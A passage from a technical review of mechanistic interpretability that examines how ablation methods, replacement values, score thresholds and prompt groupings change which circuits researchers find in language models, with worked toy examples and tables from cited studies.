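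Researchers can also trace paths through the model's own neurons, which avoids using a transcoder that could introduce a different mechanism. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies this way and got similar results. However, Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did much better than neurons on their measures of interpretability and graph quality.

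None of these changes explains why a head attends where it does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. This is difficult because attention depends on pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to, so the number of possible explanations grows quickly. The research group OpenMOSS has instead built replacement models with readable attention components as well as transcoders, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, can produce such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. These extensions aren't yet standard. Draye and colleagues' library still freezes attention patterns, which they list among its limitations.

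## How the removal method and the required score change the result

The five views differ in what they require of a slice, but researchers mostly check them in the same way, by replacing values inside the model and measuring the output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested three published circuits to see how much of the resulting score reflects the slice and how much reflects the experiment. The indirect object circuit had a published score of 87%, but it scored above 100% under some reasonable variations of the test and below 0% under others.

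According to Miller and colleagues, an ablation involves six choices. Researchers choose the units of the graph, whether to remove nodes, edges or whole paths, what values to put in their place, and at which token positions. They also choose whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the subgraph or on everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

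### What each replacement value removes

Suppose a head writes 6 when the answer is "John" and 4 when it is "Mary". Later components may rely on the average of 5, which is common to both kinds of prompt, but only the deviation of 1 above or below it carries information about the name. The table shows what the usual replacements do on a "John" prompt.

| Replacement | Value passed on | Usual level of 5 | Information about the name |
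|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | removed | removed |
| Average over both kinds of prompt | 5 | kept | removed |
| Value from a "Mary" prompt | 4 | kept | replaced with the wrong name |

For narrow tasks, Miller and colleagues consider it more principled to replace removed activations with averages or values from other prompts than with zeros. Both methods keep whatever is constant across the prompts, so a subgraph for choosing between two names doesn't have to include the parts of the model that handle general grammar.

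Each replacement can also put the model in a state it never normally enters. The head in this example never writes 0, so zeroing it gives later components an unfamiliar input. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) avoids zeros because an unfamiliar input might lower performance even if the edge doesn't matter. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) demonstrates the problem in image models that process a few extra "register" tokens along with the image. Setting these tokens to zero disrupted attention patterns in one layer after another, while replacing them with averages preserved the patterns.

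Averages aren't always normal values either, since this head writes 4 or 6 but never the average, 5. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this objection, and also that averaging can remove variation the model needs. The study still uses averages, partly because they gave much more complete circuits than patching between prompts. Patching probably gave less complete circuits because it leaves in place everything that two similar prompts share.

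A component really does produce the values taken from its runs on other prompts, but the rest of the patched run may come from the clean prompt, and the combination may never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compares altered activations with natural ones. According to *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, that work shows some large patching effects are spurious because the patch activates circuits that ordinary inputs never reach. The library flags patched values unusually far from a component's normal range, but treats them as a serious problem only if the patch also changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference.

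### Three circuits tested again

Wang and colleagues specified the indirect object circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but tested it by removing heads. Their test keeps all connections between the circuit's heads, including any that the circuit doesn't specify. Removing edges cuts these unspecified connections as well. Miller and colleagues tried removing edges, along with several other changes.

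| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove edges instead of heads | substantially higher |
| Use values from other prompts instead of averages | lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore the specified token positions | lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | higher |
| Use prompts that mention the right name second instead of first | higher |

Removing edges while distinguishing between token positions gave a median score well over 100%. This is worrying because this version of the test matches the published hypothesis most closely. The subgraph includes the negative name movers, so the overshoot isn't just due to omitting them. The connections that only the edge test removes apparently lowered the logit difference on balance.

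The second circuit completes Python documentation in a four-layer model without MLPs. Its discoverers had removed heads by replacing their outputs with values from other prompts, ignoring token positions. When Miller and colleagues removed edges instead, using averages gave a much better score than using values from other prompts. Keeping each part only at its specified token positions also made a large difference. It gave low scores, which suggests that the circuit's parts also matter at positions missing from its description. On the indirect object task, the same restriction had raised the score, so no fixed correction would make published scores comparable.

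The third circuit, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing everything with averages reduced accuracy to about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Replacing everything with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduced it to 0%, because those values favored a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% with this kind of replacement. Miller and colleagues don't think this refutes the original study, whose goal was to locate where the model recalls facts, not to find a complete circuit.

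### The ablation partly defines the task

These results might only mean that some tests are better than others. To check whether one subgraph is correct regardless of the test, Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. At each position in a string, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

One edge in this model carries information that the program uses only to tell where each token is. Positions are the same on every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt preserves this information, and the slice can omit the edge. Replacing the value with zero destroys the information, so the slice must include the edge. Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the correct slice when they compared three search methods, but those methods used values from other prompts, so they seemed to make mistakes.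 When Miller and colleagues defined the correct slice using values from other prompts and made all three methods work on edges, every method recovered it perfectly.

They concluded that "the ablation partly determines the task". A set of prompts alone doesn't determine the best subgraph, because researchers also have to decide whether the task includes working out the positions.

The four-component model, $y = 4\cdot\max(A,B) - 3\cdot C\cdot(1-D)$, shows how this can change which slice a researcher chooses. So far, "off" has meant 0. If each component is on in half of some set of reference prompts, its average is 0.5. The slice {A} then outputs

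$$4\cdot 1 - 3\cdot 0.5\cdot(1-0.5) = 3.25$$

With every component at 0.5, the baseline is 1.25, and the full model still outputs 4. {A} therefore scores $(3.25-1.25)/(4-1.25)$, or 73%, although the same slice scored 100% before. The last column uses values from a single prompt where only C is on, so the baseline is −3.

| Slice | Off = 0 | Off = 0.5 | Values from a prompt with only C on |
|---|---|---|---|
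| {A} | 100% | 73% | 57% |
| {A, C} | 25% | 45% | 57% |
| {D} | 0% | 27% | 43% |
| {A, D} | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The smallest slice that scores at least 85% is {A} if removed parts are set to 0, but it has to include D under either of the other replacements. Setting C to 0 turns it off, so nothing needs to suppress it. The other replacements leave C at least partly on, so the slice needs D to suppress it. {D} alone scores 43% in the last column, although it supplies none of the answer, because it prevents C from pushing the output below zero.

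Miller and colleagues recommend testing a subgraph as it was specified, so one made of edges at particular positions calls for removing edges at those positions. Beyond that, they think there is often no clearly correct removal method, and the choice depends on the question. For the indirect object task, they suggest replacing removed activations with zeros if the subgraph should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and with averages if it should cover only the choice between names.

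The suggestion about averages is convincing, but zeros seem a poor choice for the broader question. Zeros also remove the usual activation levels that later components need, so the subgraph may include many components that have nothing to do with names. Averages over sentences that don't call for a name would probably better isolate the decision to produce one.

### What later studies add

Later work confirms that the difference between keeping nodes and keeping edges can be very large. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find subgraphs with which Pythia models copy a token from earlier in the text. They tested these subgraphs by keeping only the selected edges, and again by keeping every outgoing edge of any component where a selected edge starts. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, whereas it had lowered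 the score of the indirect object circuit.

The replacement value can matter just as much. Senthil Kumar trained models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, and accepted slices only if they worked with replacement values from corrupted prompts. With averages instead, the slices for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in another.

The choice of replacement values can also change which search method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for ranking the parts of a model by importance. Several gradient-based methods did well when the test replaced removed parts with values from other prompts, but much less well when it used zeros. The lowest expected value of one accuracy measure also depended on the replacement. It was 0 with values from other prompts, which pushed the model toward the wrong answer, and about 0.5 with zeros, because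 the model then chose between two answers at chance.

Other results depend less on the removal method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed slices from five models on six tasks, leaving the rest of each model running. For slices made of heads and MLP layers, the drops in accuracy with zeros and with averages had a correlation of 0.97. Their measure of necessity, which compares removing a slice with removing random parts, was also similar on average (0.56 with zeros and 0.59 with averages for slices found with EAP-IG). Individual figures differed more. For one set of slices made of neurons, necessity in one model was 0.49 with zeros and 0.36 with averages.

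*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tested heads that let a model learn from examples to add 1 to every sum. All three ways of removing these heads made the model return to ordinary addition on every problem. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) similarly found that the smaller slices its method took from a single weight matrix kept their advantage over competing methods when the removed parts were replaced with zeros instead of averages.

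These findings may be compatible with the others, because each of these three studies intervened on a limited part of the model, while a faithfulness test usually replaces almost everything, often 98% or more of the edges. Senthil Kumar's results suggest that the replacement value matters more as more edges are removed. If so, claims that particular parts are necessary may depend less on the removal method than claims that a small part of the model is sufficient. This pattern is only plausible, because none of these studies varied the number of removed parts across all the methods.

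### How high the score has to be

Even with a fixed test, the size of a slice depends on the score researchers require. Many papers use the 85% threshold of Hanna and colleagues, including *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which traces refusal and sycophancy through language models. This threshold is arbitrary, and a different one can reverse a comparison.

The clearest example is *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), which trained two copies of GPT-2 small on the same additional billion tokens. One copy had standard training. The other had adversarial training, in which a program slightly shifts the input embeddings to make the predictions worse and the model learns to predict well despite the shifts. Both copies gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on more than 99% of indirect object prompts.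 Elimadi ranked each copy's edges with EAP-IG and scored subgraphs of various sizes.

| Edges in the slice | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust model | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At a required score of 70%, the standard model's slice is smaller, with 512 edges against the robust model's 1,000. At 80% and 85%, both slices have 1,000 edges. At 90%, the robust model's slice is smaller, with 1,000 edges against 4,000, and at 95% it has 2,000 against 16,000. So the same experiment could support the claim that adversarial training makes slices larger, smaller, or no different, depending on the required score.

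Elimadi doesn't count a subgraph as a circuit if it scores below 85%, and so bases the conclusion on the higher thresholds. The robust model's advantage at those thresholds also appeared in three other adversarially trained models that passed the study's checks, and in a pair of models trained on different text. The advantage is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although all the models started from GPT-2 small and the main evidence comes from one task.

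The exact ratios are less certain. The standard model's score barely changes between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so lowering the requirement from 90% to 88% would halve its slice from 4,000 edges to 2,000. The robust model reaches 97% with 2,000 edges but drops to 92% with 4,000. If a slice had to stay above 95% at every larger size tested, the robust model would need 8,000 edges, and its advantage at that threshold would shrink from eightfold to twofold. The tie at 85% is approximate because Elimadi tested no sizes between 512 and 1,000.

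The percentage also depends on the baseline, the logit difference that counts as 0%. Hanna and colleagues' baseline was close to zero, so a slice needed a logit difference of about 3.2 to score 85%. Elimadi's corrupted prompts swap the two names, so the model favours the wrong one. If the swap exactly reversed the full model's difference of 3.80, the baseline would be −3.80, and a slice would need a difference of only about 2.7 to score 85%. The same slice would score 70% against Hanna and colleagues' baseline.

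### Averaging over prompts

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts and then computed one percentage. Researchers can instead compute a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the slice has 3 and 0.5. The first method gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. The second averages 75% and 500%, which gives 288%.

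Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave substantially higher scores for the indirect object circuit. Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model barely prefers either name, because the denominator is then close to zero. Both methods are still in use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* divides one average by another, while *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) averages the fractions for individual prompts.

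Averaging first avoids the extreme percentages but can hide large errors. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 on every prompt, and the subgraph has 0 on half of them and 8 on the rest, the subgraph scores 100% even though it matches the model on none of them. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the indirect object prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model much better on average than on many individual prompts. They recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

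*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* reports scores above 100% without capping them and labels them as overshoot, so readers can see that the slice doesn't behave like the model. Capping them at 100% would make an overshoot look like a perfect match and would lower the average.

### What a paper has to report

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution implicit. A reader needs all three, as well as the other choices that Miller and colleagues list. The reader also needs the order of averaging and the raw values for the full model and the baseline. Comparisons of subgraph size also need scores at a range of sizes, as Elimadi provides, because a single threshold can hide a plateau or a reversal.

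In its refusal experiments, *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* uses two runs as the endpoints of the scale: an ordinary run on a harmful prompt, and a run in which the researchers remove one direction from the activations. The slice explains the difference between these runs, but it may not show how refusal normally forms from the prompt. The paper therefore calls it a "reconstruction circuit".

The baseline should also remove the same parts of the model as the test does. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for neurons that Llama models use for arithmetic in symbols, words and code. Their baseline replaced all attention heads and MLP neurons with averages, but their test of a slice replaced only MLP neurons in the later layers. An empty slice could score above 0 because the test leaves attention and the earlier layers intact. They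 state this limit and compare their slices with random neurons, which did consistently worse. Reporting an empty slice's score under the same test would show how much the intact parts contribute.

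## Whether there is one right slice across prompts, tasks and runs

Two teams could agree on the ablation, the baseline and the required score, and still publish different slices for the same behaviour. They may have used different search methods, prompt samples or task wordings, or one of them may have made a mistake. But both could also be right, because a model can contain several slices that pass every test, or use different parts on different prompts.

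### Many slices that pass the same tests

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* notes that several different slices of one network can implement the same mapping from inputs to outputs. The source of the outputs is then non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence fits several explanations equally well.

The clearest evidence comes from networks small enough to check completely. Researchers trained tiny MLPs on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. An explanation consisted of a slice, meaning the neurons and connections that compute the function, and the sequence of logic gates they carry out. Researchers can find a slice that works and then interpret it, or they can state an algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it under interventions. Neither approach gave a unique answer. Several slices reproduced the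 function, and one slice could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the intervention test, and one algorithm could match several places in the network.

A single slice can have two interpretations. In a made-up example, two neurons, U and V, both respond more strongly when more of the network's two inputs are on, and the output is $(U-V)/0.3$.

| Inputs that are on | U | V | Output |
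|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network computes XOR. If we count U as active above 0.25 and V as active above 0.6, then U detects "at least one" and V detects "both". If we instead use thresholds of 0.75 for U and 0.1 for V, the two neurons swap roles. Either way, the output is "at least one but not both", and each interpretation is correct for every input.

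An interchange intervention distinguishes the two interpretations. Suppose one input is on, and we give U the value it has when both are on. The output becomes $(1-0.2)/0.3$, or about 2.7, which is closer to 1 than to 0. The first interpretation predicts 1, because U still detects "at least one". The second predicts 0, because U now signals "both". The first interpretation also passes the other five possible swaps, and the second fails all of them.

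One reply to non-identifiability is to add stricter criteria, especially causal ones. This works in the example, but in the networks that researchers enumerated, several explanations remained after the intervention test. Another reply is to accept several valid explanations. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique one, but having several is more worrying for someone who wants to know how the network reached its output. It's also possible that no criterion will ever narrow the explanations to one.

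Some of these conflicts are only apparent. In the four-component model, {A} and {B} contradict each other only if someone presents each as the whole mechanism.

### Ranking every slice of a tiny network

Another set of experiments shows how far extra criteria can reduce the number of candidate slices. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers with two neurons each, and one output, and its task is again XOR. Its ten connections can be kept or removed in only 1,024 ways. Several sets of neurons computed XOR perfectly, and many of these sets weren't contained in one another. Choosing the smallest slice didn't identify a single one either, because slices with the same number of connections could have different graphs.

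The researchers then compared the two best sets of neurons on harder tests, using the version of each that kept the most connections.

1. **Unusual inputs.** They added noise to the inputs, or multiplied them so that they were far outside the normal range. Neither set was clearly better.
2. **Changes to single neurons.** When they changed neurons inside the slice within their normal range, one set followed the full network slightly more closely. Extreme changes inside the slice revealed little, and extreme changes outside it broke both slices.
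3. **Patching the whole slice.** They tested whether the slice's clean values could restore the output in a corrupted run, and whether its corrupted values could destroy the output in a clean run. Several sets passed both tests perfectly.
4. **Patching everything else.** They asked the same two questions about the parts outside the slice. On these tests, one set of neurons scored higher than all the others.

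This supports the second and third views, because only the tests that examined what the slice had left out found a winner. But all versions of the winning set, which differed in their connections, got the same score, probably because the tests replace the values of neurons and not what individual connections carry. The remaining ambiguity is therefore about connections, which most search methods for language models are designed to choose.

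The ranking also depended on how the researchers trained the network. When they trained it without noise, one slice withstood noise better and another did better on inputs outside the normal range. Neither result shows which slice is right, and nobody can list all the alternative slices of a language model before comparing them.

### One slice for two tasks

These experiments keep the task fixed. For a language model, researchers also have to decide which prompts belong together. The usual search scores each edge on every prompt, averages the scores and keeps the edges with the highest averages. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that this procedure assumes the model processes all the prompts in the same way. The procedure always returns one slice, so it can't show when that assumption is false.

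To show this, they mixed two-number addition with entity binding. In entity binding, a prompt says which object is in each box, and the model has to name the object in a particular box. They used EAP-IG to find a slice with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B for each task and for an equal mixture of the two.

| Prompts used in the search | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
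| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task slices fail on each other's prompts, while the mixed slice does well on both kinds. Comparing the slices' edges suggests that the model does not use one mechanism for both tasks, though someone who saw only the mixed slice and its scores might conclude that it does. Of the edges in the mixed slice, 28% were in both single-task slices, 15% only in the addition slice, 55% only in the entity-binding slice, and 2% in neither. Rai and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 small, with Qwen2.5-7B and with other search methods.

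All three slices have about the same number of edges, so the mixed slice contains only about 43% of the addition slice, yet it scores just as well on addition. More than half of the addition slice's edges were therefore unnecessary for its score, at least once a few other edges were added to the rest. Much of the detail in a large slice may not be specific to the task.

### Several slices for one task

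A mixture of two tasks is artificial, but the same thing could happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task. In the indirect-object task, for example, they used sentences with three people instead of two, or letters instead of names. They found a slice for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a slice as failing to transfer if it scored lower than the variant's own slice by more than expected from sampling variation.

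| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the total mostly reflects that task. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transfer both ways. Pairs from repeated sequences always transfer both ways, so changing the wording or content doesn't necessarily change the slice.

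One-way transfer is the most common result and the hardest to interpret. One mechanism may include the other. In Llama, a slice for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the slice for two numbers didn't work for three. Alternatively, two different mechanisms may overlap. Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that fail in both directions as their best evidence of different mechanisms.

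Another explanation is that a slice may leave out something the model uses on both variants because it didn't vary in the search. In Qwen, the slice for prompts that ask about the first object scored 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. If every prompt in the search asks about the first object, patching may not detect the parts that track position, just as it missed the position information in Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer. The model could then have one mechanism for all eight positions, with each search recovering a different part of it. The overlap between slices fell gradually as the positions moved apart, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbours to 0.41 for the first and eighth. That suggests a gradual shift in what the model uses more than separate mechanisms.

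Rai and colleagues also cite several studies that found multiple mechanisms using other methods. One found that models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than one algorithm. Another found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding, where earlier work had described a single slice. These findings make it more likely that at least some of the transfer failures are real.

#### Different wordings, different edges

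Wu and colleagues studied how slices vary with wording alone. They found a separate slice for each of 1,000 prompts, written from several templates, and compared their edges. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and slices shared many edges within a group but almost none between groups. Slices also depended on the template in the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, and in another model, Pythia-160M.

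Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete slice for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. In one example, they took a slice that favoured plural verbs on one prompt and tried to use it to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but the model moved towards singular verbs.

This is good evidence that a slice from one set of templates may not work on others, but weaker evidence that no slice can cover a task. The mixed slice for addition and entity binding covered both whole tasks. Low overlap also doesn't imply failure to transfer. In Rai and colleagues' data, median overlap was about the same for pairs that transferred one way (0.55) and both ways (0.54), though lower for pairs that didn't transfer at all (0.45).

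Training might reduce the problem if it forced a model to handle all the templates with the same parts. Wu and colleagues tested this on models trained to have very few nonzero weights. As the number of nonzero weights fell, slices for different templates overlapped more, but so did slices for different tasks, by a similar amount. The models may simply have been reusing the same few parts for unrelated purposes.

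### Grouping prompts before the search

If a model uses different mechanisms for different prompts in a dataset, researchers can try to separate the prompts by mechanism. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts and then running an ordinary search on each group.

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record only whether each edge is in the set.
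3. Compress each of these long lists to 20 numbers.
4. Group the prompts whose numbers are similar, using a standard clustering algorithm.

The method separated different tasks easily. In GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of indirect object prompts and repeated sequences into seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. The slices from each group worked mainly on prompts from the same task.

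Within a task, the results were mixed. In seven pairs of variants, neither variant's slice transferred to the other. For these pairs, nearly all the prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant. In four of the seven, the groups' slices also clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth showed the same pattern more weakly. Random groups produced such a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also had to give the algorithm the number of variants, because otherwise it split the prompts into too many groups.

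They rightly treat the groups as hypotheses, because prompts with different wording can activate different edges even when the model then does the same thing with the information. Using a separate slice for each group also requires explaining what the prompts in a group have in common and which slice applies to a new prompt.

### The indirect object circuit on new prompts

Testing a slice on new prompts can also reveal that it works for the wrong reason. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the indirect object circuit on prompts where its supposed algorithm should fail. The algorithm is to find the names, remove the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John was happy. Mary gave a drink to", both names occur twice, so no name remains. If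 another sentence about John is added before the last one, "John" occurs three times, and an algorithm that removes the most repeated name would wrongly output "Mary".

| Mentions of the right name | Model's logit difference | Slice's logit difference | Slice divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model does worse on the new prompts, as Wang and colleagues had already seen, but it still usually scores the right name above the wrong one. The slice's performance hardly drops.

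Nainani and colleagues traced the slice's success to the way researchers run it. The slice's specification fixes which token positions its heads read from. Its duplicate token heads read from the second "Mary", because "Mary" was the only repeated name in the original prompts. When researchers run the slice, they replace the paths from other tokens to these heads with averages, so the heads can't detect that "John" is also repeated. They detect only the repetition of "Mary", the S-inhibition heads suppress "Mary", and the slice answers "John".

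The full model doesn't get this help. One of its S-inhibition heads splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the slice the same head attends mainly to "Mary". So the slice reaches the right answer through a mechanism that exists only in the ablated model.

Nainani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. When they searched for new slices on the two kinds of prompt, they found all the heads of the original circuit, with 92% and 85% edge overlap. The new slices only added edges from the extra tokens. This supports the claim that the model uses the same heads on all three kinds of prompt, but the algorithm can't explain why the full model still prefers "John" when both names are repeated.

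The result also shows a weakness in Rai and colleagues' transfer test, which counts a failure only when a slice scores too low. A slice that scores 2.59 on new prompts would pass. Some of the 43 pairs that transferred both ways might contain slices that score too high on the other variant. A test that also penalised scores that are too high would be more informative.

### Variation between runs and settings

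Slices can also differ when the task and wording stay the same. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same large set, ran EAP-IG on the same model with each sample, and got different slices.

They trace part of this to how EAP-IG scores an edge. The method multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, although an activation may change very little over one stretch of the path between the two prompts and a lot over another. Their own method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

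$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a} \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big)$$

Here $x^0$ to $x^K$ are evenly spaced points on the path between the prompts, $a^k$ is the activation at point $k$, and $M$ is the output measure.

Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises steadily to 1. The output rises by 4 per unit of activation until the activation reaches 0.1 and then stays flat, so the total change in output is 0.4. With many small steps, CEAP gives 0.4. EAP-IG gives 2.2, because the gradient is 4 over the first 55% of the path, including the half where the activation doesn't change. Under EAP-IG, this edge could therefore rank above one with a real effect of 1.

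Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks separate branches by the size of their real effects when the branches add up to the output, while EAP-IG may not. In tests on four models, CEAP's slices overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Both methods were tested on the same models, so at least the extra variation in EAP-IG's slices came from the search.

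Scores also vary between prompts, even when researchers find a separate slice for each one. On one agreement prompt, a slice with 31 edges had an error of 0.27, where 0 is perfect, but the error rose to about 80 with more edges. As with Miller and colleagues' extreme percentages, the largest errors occur when the full model has almost no preference. A second reason, according to Wu and colleagues, is that importance is spread more evenly over the edges on such prompts, so a slice with a fixed number of edges captures a smaller share of it. They consider this variation mostly harmless because the actual gap between the slice's output and the model's tends to be smaller on these prompts.

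#### A consensus among attribution graphs

For attribution graphs, the pruning threshold alone can change the result. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned the same graph with several settings and recorded how often each edge survived:

$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of settings that keep edge } e}{\text{number of settings}}$$

Edges that survive in every setting form the core. Those that survive in at least half the settings, but not all, are "contingent", and the rest count as noise.

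If each setting is just stricter than the last, the core is the smallest graph, so Parekh combined strict limits on nodes with loose limits on edges, and the reverse. With nine such settings, two pruned graphs shared on average about a third of their combined edges, in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each comparison used the same model, prompt and transcoder, so all of this disagreement came from the researcher's choice of threshold.

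The core was about one-fortieth the size of all the pruned graphs combined, but its edges carried about 80% of the total edge weight in Gemma's original graphs. On 20 prompts, Parekh patched the core's nodes with values from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards that answer as patching every node that survived any setting. Patching the same number of random nodes moved it 20% as far.

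The core is therefore a reasonable summary of what doesn't depend on the threshold. But every setting starts from the same graph, so an error in the transcoder, such as a skipped step, can appear in all of them. In a smaller analysis, an edge's stability was also only weakly related to its importance, with a correlation of 0.29 between stability and the effect of ablating the edge.

Taking a consensus across separate searches would be riskier. In the four-component model, a search under the third view's rule returns {A, D} or {B, D}, depending on the order of deletion. The only component common to both results is D, which supplies none of the answer. This is why Parekh's contingent edges matter. They carried 45% of the total influence in the smaller analysis, and some may belong to real alternative paths.

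### Combining slices of single prompts

Many of these difficulties come from averaging over prompts too early. An alternative is to explain one prompt at a time and combine the explanations afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this is safe only if the parts outside each explanation can be removed in any combination.

They illustrate the danger with the useless decomposition from the third view. It has one invented component for each prompt, plus another that never counts as important and makes up the difference between the invented components and the model's actual weights. This decomposition amounts to a lookup table, so it gives no guidance about new prompts.

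A network with two weights shows how such a table fails. It multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by 3, then adds the results. On the prompt (1, 1) it outputs 5, and on (1, 2) it outputs 8.

| Components switched on | Combined weights | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first prompt's component | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| The second prompt's component | (0, 4) | 4 | 8 |
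| Both prompts' components | (5, 4) | 9 | 13 |
| Both, plus the remainder (−3, −1) | (2, 3) | 5 | 8 |

Each component works perfectly on its own prompt when everything else is off, so both pass the first view's test. But both misrepresent the network, since each ignores one of the inputs. The error shows up when both are on, because the output is then wrong on both prompts.

Under the third view's rule, this can't happen. If $S_1$ is the slice for prompt $x_1$ and $S_2$ the slice for $x_2$, then the union of the two contains each of them, and the rule requires

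$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

Researchers could then start with single prompts, combine their slices into an account of bracket closing or pronouns, and continue towards the whole model.

The rule is enough to make combining slices safe, but it is stricter than necessary, because only the unions of actual slices have to work, not every set that an adversary could construct. Researchers could test those unions directly by adding slices from other prompts and measuring how far the output moves. The mixed slice for addition and entity binding is encouraging, because adding many entity-binding edges didn't lower its score on addition. But it is only one combination of two tasks, and an account of a whole model would involve far more combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition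 is robust enough for combining slices, mainly because nobody knows how much robustness that requires.

### Telling an unstable search from real alternatives

When two searches on the same prompts disagree, the cause may be the search, the model or both. CEAP's improvement shows that better scoring can remove some of the disagreement. But Chen, Zhu and colleagues made runs more consistent by keeping both inputs of OR gates, which suggests that some runs differ because the model contains alternative paths. Rai and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found several slices with little overlap can support the same task.

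Removing edges from the full model could distinguish between these causes. Suppose two runs return slices P and Q, and both score well. A researcher removes the edges found only in P, then those found only in Q, and finally both sets together.

| Only P's edges removed | Only Q's edges removed | Both sets removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| little effect | little effect | little effect | the extra edges are unnecessary, and the search is unstable |
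| little effect | little effect | large effect | the model contains alternatives, and each run found one |
| large effect | little effect | large effect | Q leaves out something the model relies on |

For {A, D} and {B, D}, removing A or B alone leaves the output at 4, and removing both reduces it to 0, as in the second row. The researcher would also need to remove the same number of similarly strong edges from elsewhere, since removing more edges usually does more damage. The first row can be misleading if the extra edges cancel one another, so it would help to remove parts of each set too. The second row, like any test that only removes parts, doesn't show whether both alternatives were active or one was a dormant backup.

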